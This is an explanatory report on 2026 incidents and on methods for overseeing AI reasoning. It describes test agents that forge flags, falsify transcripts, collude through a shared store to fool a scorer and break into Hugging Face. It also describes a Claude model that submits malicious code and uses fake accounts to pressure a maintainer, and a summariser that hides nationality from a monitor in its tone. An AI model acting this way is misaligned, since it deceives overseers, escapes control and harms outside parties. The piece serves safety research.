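In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

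The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For it, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the weakness specified in their target could not be used to break in.

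Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce any flag without breaking into anything. METR believes that submitting these flags would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their activity over the next few days was an attempt to fool this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

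| What the agents tried | How far they had got by 13 July |
|---|---|
| Replacing the target with an easier one | They built easier versions but could not get the system to use them |
| Learning how to trick the scorer | They got some information about it but found no general method |
| Altering their own transcripts | They could disguise new actions but could not erase old ones |

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], coordinated much of this work. It gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents divided these further. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to take part.

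The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' effort to understand the scorer, because they expected records of other ExploitGym runs to contain clues. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and found that over 90% of them soon joined in.

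The chains of thought show that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR also describes one agent that concluded the activity was malicious and stayed out.

At least 20% of the agents that METR studied expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified part of one by appearing to run one command while running another. The falsifications that METR found were small and obvious tests. According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One agent, representative of the most severe cases, submitted malicious code with a misleading description. In the other cases, the agents reasoned about the automatic scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident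 depend on the same transcripts.

METR's investigation could not establish how this behaviour arose in training, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question and the investigators could not run the main model. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI said in a separate presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If the boards helped those agents score better, an outcome reward would have strengthened that habit. That would directly link the training to the attack, but METR could not check this.

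In the same presentation, OpenAI said that agents had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR's investigation did not cover those events either.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident that month. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all of this behaviour, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs with that model.

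| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| All others | 79 | 1 | 2 |

The two remaining actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

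The conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also misconfigured the challenge, leaving it with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had not expected models with alignment training to need an explicit ban on manipulating people.

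Mythos 5 might be excused if it believed the whole situation was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by replaying the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often did reason that the people it was targeting were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

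A sincere belief that nobody real was involved is therefore unlikely to explain all the attacks, and the reasoning may sometimes have been an excuse. However, a model may reason differently while working on a task than when answering a question about it, so the direct answers do not establish what the model believed was real during the task.

The fake accounts were a different failure of honesty from o3's cheating. METR found that o3 openly described its cheating in its output, whereas Mythos 5 lied to an outsider and gave bad reasons for thinking the lie did not matter. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

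### Are newer models better behaved?

In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the drop in attacks.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave worse elsewhere. But recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. Mythos 5 often used the idea that it was in a simulation as a reason to go ahead. METR had warned in 2025 that if blatant cheating disappeared, researchers would have to check whether it had stopped or only become harder to see.

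At OpenAI, by contrast, rates rose from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did had any real effect. With its cyber safeguards turned off, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and it created fake identities. Milder cheating remained widespread, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

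Severe incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and agents' logs. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no incidents as severe beyond the same four.

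That is substantial evidence against the idea that heavy reinforcement learning makes models routinely attack outsiders. It is weaker evidence about smaller failures, because the search began with signs of internet access and would miss a model that altered its tests without going online. The search also relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the agents that AI companies use for their own work, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* gives two examples from the study. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software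 and added code to erase the evidence. An Anthropic model cheated on a task although the programmer had told it not to. METR's researchers did not think the findings were cause for alarm yet, in part because they doubted any of the models could hide a large rogue operation.

The worst conduct occurred in unusual settings. Both main incidents involved tests that asked the models to hack, and in both, some or all of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Even so, Mythos 5 took no unauthorised action in 34 of its 43 runs. In less extreme settings, models mostly do what people ask, as they must to complete freelance projects to a professional standard. Developers also train them to follow instructions and be honest, and this training evidently has a large effect. But the incidents undermine the assumption that the effect will hold when a model is under strong pressure to achieve a result and has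 no honest way to do so.

### The 2018 warning and the corrigibility argument

Christiano and colleagues' warning about proxies was correct, including some of its details. They feared that a system trained on satisfaction scores would keep up false appearances, and the ExploitGym agents spent days trying to make a cheat look like a legitimate success.

Surprisingly, this happened on what the 2018 paper had treated as the easy case. In Go, the rules settle who has won, so a player cannot appear to win without winning. Software tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, and they run on a computer that an agent may be able to alter. A proof checker comes close to the standard of Go for a fixed statement, but most software testing falls well short. The left-hand column of the 2018 grid therefore contained some of the problems that the paper associated with the right-hand column.

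The cheating also continued when there was no longer a reward for it. Christiano had told Yudkowsky to expect agents whose aims differ from their training objective, and the ExploitGym agents are a reasonable example. They were trying to satisfy a scorer they imagined, but METR found no such scorer in the test, and a simpler cheat would have passed.

The Hugging Face agents were not corrigible in Christiano's broad sense, which includes keeping overseers informed and in control. They falsified records and escaped the isolation that OpenAI had planned. There is less evidence on whether they would have accepted correction. Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off their access, so it is unknown whether they would have stopped if told to.

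None of this tests Christiano's argument that corrigibility would survive repeated amplification, because no developer trained these models by amplification. The message board somewhat resembled an amplified system, in that hundreds of copies divided up a problem, shared partial results and achieved things that probably none of them could have achieved alone. The larger system was more capable than its members but no more corrigible, as Yudkowsky expected. But Christiano assumed that the copies were already corrigible and that a person directed them, and neither was true of the message board.

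A fair experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same programming tasks, some with flawed tests. One copy would learn from the test results and the other from the approval of a human overseer. The overseer would have help from earlier copies of the model and could inspect how each program passed its tests. Researchers could count how often each model tampered with the tests on new problems, including impossible ones. The second model would have an advantage only if its overseer noticed the tampering. If the overseer missed subtle cheats, training on approval would reinforce them, just as training on test results does.

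## What became of the planned oversight of reasoning?

Developers have mostly stopped trying to supervise how a model reasons while they train it. In the 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano had hoped that agents would pick up corrigibility while learning to reason under human supervision. He thought programmers could already write code that was reasonably likely to achieve this, though they couldn't know in advance that it would.

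### Scoring every step

In 2023, OpenAI tried step-by-step supervision for mathematics on a large scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two kinds of reward model, both built on GPT-4's base model. Outcome reward models learn from whether each solution's final answer is right, while process reward models learn from people's labels on the individual steps.

The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. The final dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model must have scored at least one of their steps wrongly. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

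The process reward model scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying those probabilities. Five steps at 98% each give a score of 0.90. If one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18.

In the main test, another model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one. With the process reward model choosing, 78.2% of the answers were right on 500 problems that later became the MATH-500 test. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process reward model was also ahead on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining:

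| Exam | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All questions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison was not entirely fair. To correct for this, the researchers ran smaller experiments in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and every small reward model learned from the same solutions, and step labels again produced better results.

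Lightman and colleagues thought step labels were safer too, because they directly reward reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods usually perform somewhat worse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Step labels performed better, so Lightman's team called the tax negative. If that had held generally, it would have more than met Christiano's condition that an aligned method should work nearly as well as its rivals.

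But the researchers used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The labellers also knew the correct final answers and judged only mathematics. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model supervised this way becomes more honest or easier to correct.

### Why outcome rewards took over

Having people label each reasoning step is far too expensive for the kind of training that produced reasoning models. In their 2023 study, Lightman and colleagues collected about 11 labels per solution. At that rate, the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training would have needed about 57 million labels, and R1-Zero's chains of thought were much longer than the solutions in that study.

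The scoring method also suits reasoning models poorly. They often make a mistake, notice it and try something else, but a score that multiplies together each step's probability of being correct would still count the abandoned mistake against them. Even a chain without mistakes scores only 0.37 if it has 1,000 steps, each rated 99.9% likely to be correct.

Adding up the scores creates the opposite problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the sum of the rewards for all the steps. Ten steps that earn 0.9 each then total 9, while 20 weaker steps that earn 0.8 each total 16, so a model can raise its reward by padding its reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can produce needlessly long reasoning unless developers add some overall constraint.

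Replacing the human labellers with a learned scorer saves money but makes the reward easier to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to criticise answers, with a process reward for matching human criticisms. At first the reward measured how many of the human criticisms the model covered, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers changed the formula, but after long training the model began to repeat identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition, which prevents only that form of exploitation.

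DeepSeek preferred rules to learned scorers even before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". DeepSeek's attempt at step scoring for R1 failed partly because the learned scorer could be exploited, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining it.

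### Where step scores survive

Step scoring remains an active research field, but models and programs now produce most of the labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to produce them. Some systems use formal verification tools to find the wrong step, and others search for the first error by repeatedly dividing the solution. One system asks people for labels only when the automatic ones are uncertain.

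Another approach estimates a step's value by sampling. Suppose a model has written three steps of a solution. A program has it finish the solution 16 times from there, and 12 attempts reach the right answer. When the program repeats this after the fourth step, only 2 of 16 do, so the fourth step is probably a mistake. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) is one of several projects that use such estimates as rewards, partly to avoid training a scorer that the model could exploit.

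Developers can use step scores to rank finished answers, guide a search or filter an agent's actions on the web. The scores suit agents because the result of a long task reveals little about which action went wrong. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proposes a practical way to build step scorers for agents. In reinforcement learning, step scores increasingly supplement an outcome check. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, adds them to GRPO in a way meant to keep the reliability of checking the final answer.

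Much of this work has lost the original safety purpose. A step's score, when estimated by sampling, measures how likely the step is to lead to the right answer, so a bad argument that happens to help scores well. On-policy distillation has a similar limit because the feedback it gives on every token often comes from a teacher trained on outcomes. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier is closer to the 2017 hope because it learned from experts to look for faults throughout a proof, but it checks whether the finished proof is valid, not whether the model reasoned as a trustworthy assistant would.

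### Judging actions by foresight

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, is the closest current counterpart to Christiano's approval-directed agents. The *MONA* paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Christiano's proposal as having a similar aim.

MONA addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now in order to cheat later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for all the reward that follows. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, training chooses action i to maximise

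rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA cuts off the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's approval:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to help.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded it for writing valid, correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. The Gemini model also earned a reward according to how many of the tests its program passed, so it could cheat by writing correct tests that were very easy to pass.

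Some invented numbers show how the two methods treat the first step:

| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, while MONA removes the incentive to prefer them. Ten runs of each method followed this pattern. The ordinary model learned to write simple tests and earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests, where the MONA model's programs did better. Both methods used the same rewards, and nobody had to detect the cheating. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

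MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the same experiment, the model could have written a program that returned the answers the tests expected without computing them. It also does not stop an agent from misleading the overseer about its current action.

The approval must also be independent of results. In another experiment, the researchers had a frozen model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval. The cheating came back because the agent learned to pass hidden information to the frozen model. Requiring independence from results rules out the sampled step scores described above.

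MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Outcome rewards are valuable largely because models can learn such strategies from them, so MONA gives up part of what made reasoning models successful. Hudson thinks short-sighted goals are often corrigible, but he expects them to reduce performance and expects MONA and process supervision to recover only some of the loss.

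Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. The break-ins of July 2026 weaken that reasoning, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented them.

It is also unclear where good approval would come from. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can instead block the camera that watches the hole and score twice. In the original data, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best resulting agent also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time.

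Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may have had too little training. Still, the learned overseer is the important case. Byrnes raised the same difficulty about approval-directed agents, which would need a learned stand-in for the person.

### A stronger overseer with a view inside

Christiano wanted the overseer to be smarter than the agent and to see how it reached its answers. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why being smarter is not enough. Suppose a strong agent B rewards a weaker agent A for an output y. If B can estimate the value of y at least as well as A can, then A does best by producing something valuable. But A may know things about how it made y that B cannot work out from y alone.

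Christiano used original art as an example. An agent might copy a little-known painting, and an overseer who saw only the result could not tell. If the agent had looked the painting up, the overseer could check a record of what it viewed, but there would be no such record if the agent had memorised the painting in its weights. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* points out that even showing the overseer everything the agent thought helps only if the overseer understands something about how the agent's mind is built.

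Developers still use models to supervise other models, but they have changed what gives the overseer its advantage. A judge model today may have a reference answer, a rubric or more computing time. It usually receives the other model's answer without the internal process that produced it.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) still treats the oversight of such work as an open problem, partly because training pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and partly because models with shared weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. In Christiano's plan, a helper would share the agent's weights so that it could explain the agent's thinking, but this similarity might also give it the same blind spots.

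### Training against the worst case

An overseer who judges well on average may still miss a rare catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler, who researched this problem, said in episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that Christiano divides alignment into two parts: overseeing a system's ordinary work and preventing catastrophic failures.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tested one approach to the second part in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. People then searched for injuries the filter missed, with help from a software tool, and the researchers trained the filter on what they found. Afterwards, people could still find failures, but it took them about twice as long.

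Greater ability doesn't remove this problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even superhuman game-playing systems like AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to opponents who look for their weaknesses. FAR.AI warned that worst-case reliability might continue to lag behind average performance.

Developers have kept this kind of training in a weaker form. People and other models attack new systems before release, and developers train on the resulting failures or add filters to catch them. This can make failures rarer but doesn't guarantee that none remain. Christiano hoped for more because he expected an overseer smarter than the agent to lead the search for failures.

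### What developers do instead

Leading developers now write down how their models should behave and train the models on those documents. OpenAI described one such method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and reasons about the rules before it answers.
2. A judge model that knows the rules keeps the best examples.
3. Developers train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so it has to remember them.
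4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules. At this stage, the judge does not see the chain of thought.

The first three steps are a small amplify-then-distill loop. The written rules help the model give a better answer, and training teaches it to do so without them. Anthropic likewise trains its Claude models on a long document it calls a constitution, whose topics include how Claude should respond to human oversight.

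Models do learn to reason about what people want from them, which was part of the 2017 hope. But people supervise mainly by writing the rules, and models apply those rules to millions of examples. A model may also know a rule and break it. For example, Claude Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and still carry one out in the same situation.

Automated audits look for such gaps. One model invents situations and plays the users, colleagues or tools in them, while the model under test responds. Another model checks the transcripts for deception, sabotage or other bad behaviour. Developers can run thousands of these tests before a release, many more than people could do by hand. The tests are less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested, as newer Claude models increasingly do.

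Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can help with that problem. Before some releases, Anthropic has looked for internal patterns linked to recognising a test and suppressed them to see whether the model behaves worse. This gives an overseer some of the view into the model that Christiano wanted, although researchers can still explain only part of what happens in a large model.

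Developers mostly use these tools to check a finished model, rather than training against what the tools find. Christiano gave a good reason for this in 2018, which was that repeatedly training against visible faults might remove only the faults that people can understand. He thought that if inspectors found even one potential catastrophe, it might be better to treat it as a near miss and rethink the project.

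### Reasoning that people can read

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues expected that the procedure a model learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training". An overseer would have needed special tools to find out how it worked. Reasoning models turned out to write much of their working in ordinary language that overseers can read, which was not part of the 2018 plan.

Reading chains of thought has been very useful. For example, it let investigators see why OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which they could not have learned from the agents' actions alone. Developers can also have another model read chains of thought and flag suspicious ones.

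A readable explanation may still leave out the real reason for an answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but never mentions the hint, its chain of thought has omitted an important cause. In experiments in 2025, leading reasoning models often used hints without mentioning them. Chains of thought are more dependable when the model has to write out its reasoning to solve the task.

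*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) measures openness about cheating more directly, as the percentage of a model's cheating responses in which a judge model finds an admission. The researchers apply this test to models improved by rewriting their instructions. What the optimiser learns is then at least written in words, rather than hidden in the weights as it is after ordinary reinforcement learning.

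The reasoning may not stay readable. Its readability comes from pretraining on human writing and from deliberate work by developers. An outcome reward does nothing to preserve it, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages in its reasoning showed.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how hidden meanings can develop. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time.

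The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning soon made better decisions than the applicants' financial information alone would allow, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, a Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the new summary included a warning that she had very little money left over.

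The reward for correct decisions was enough to produce the hidden code, and the monitor was apparently not the cause. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the code. But the second step could get the information only from the summary. A model writing an ordinary chain of thought can still see the original question, so it has less need for a code.

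Penalizing a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning is riskier, because the model may keep cheating but stop writing down its intentions, as OpenAI found in 2025. That year, researchers from several leading laboratories jointly warned that readable reasoning could easily be lost and asked developers to consider how their training choices affect it. New designs could also make reasoning unreadable by letting models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

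The incidents of 2026 suggest that models' written reasoning has stayed readable after much heavier reinforcement learning than o1 received, though the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case show that the text cannot always be trusted.

### Dropped, changed and kept

Developers dropped the parts of these ideas that needed human judgement throughout training, and kept more of the parts that could serve as a separate check.

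| Idea | What became of it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People supervise each reasoning step | Dropped from large-scale training | Labels cost too much, and outcome checks worked well |
| A model scores each step | Changed into an aid for search, ranking and finding errors | Learned scorers are easy to exploit |
| Approval by foresight | Kept in research, through MONA | It limits agents to plans that the overseer can appreciate |
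| An overseer stronger than the agent | Changed into judges with rubrics, reference answers or more time | Nobody has a general way to build an overseer that stays ahead |
| Sight of the agent's internals | Changed into inspections before release | The tools are incomplete, and training against them could hide faults |
| Training against the worst case | Kept, without a guarantee | It makes failures rarer but cannot find them all |
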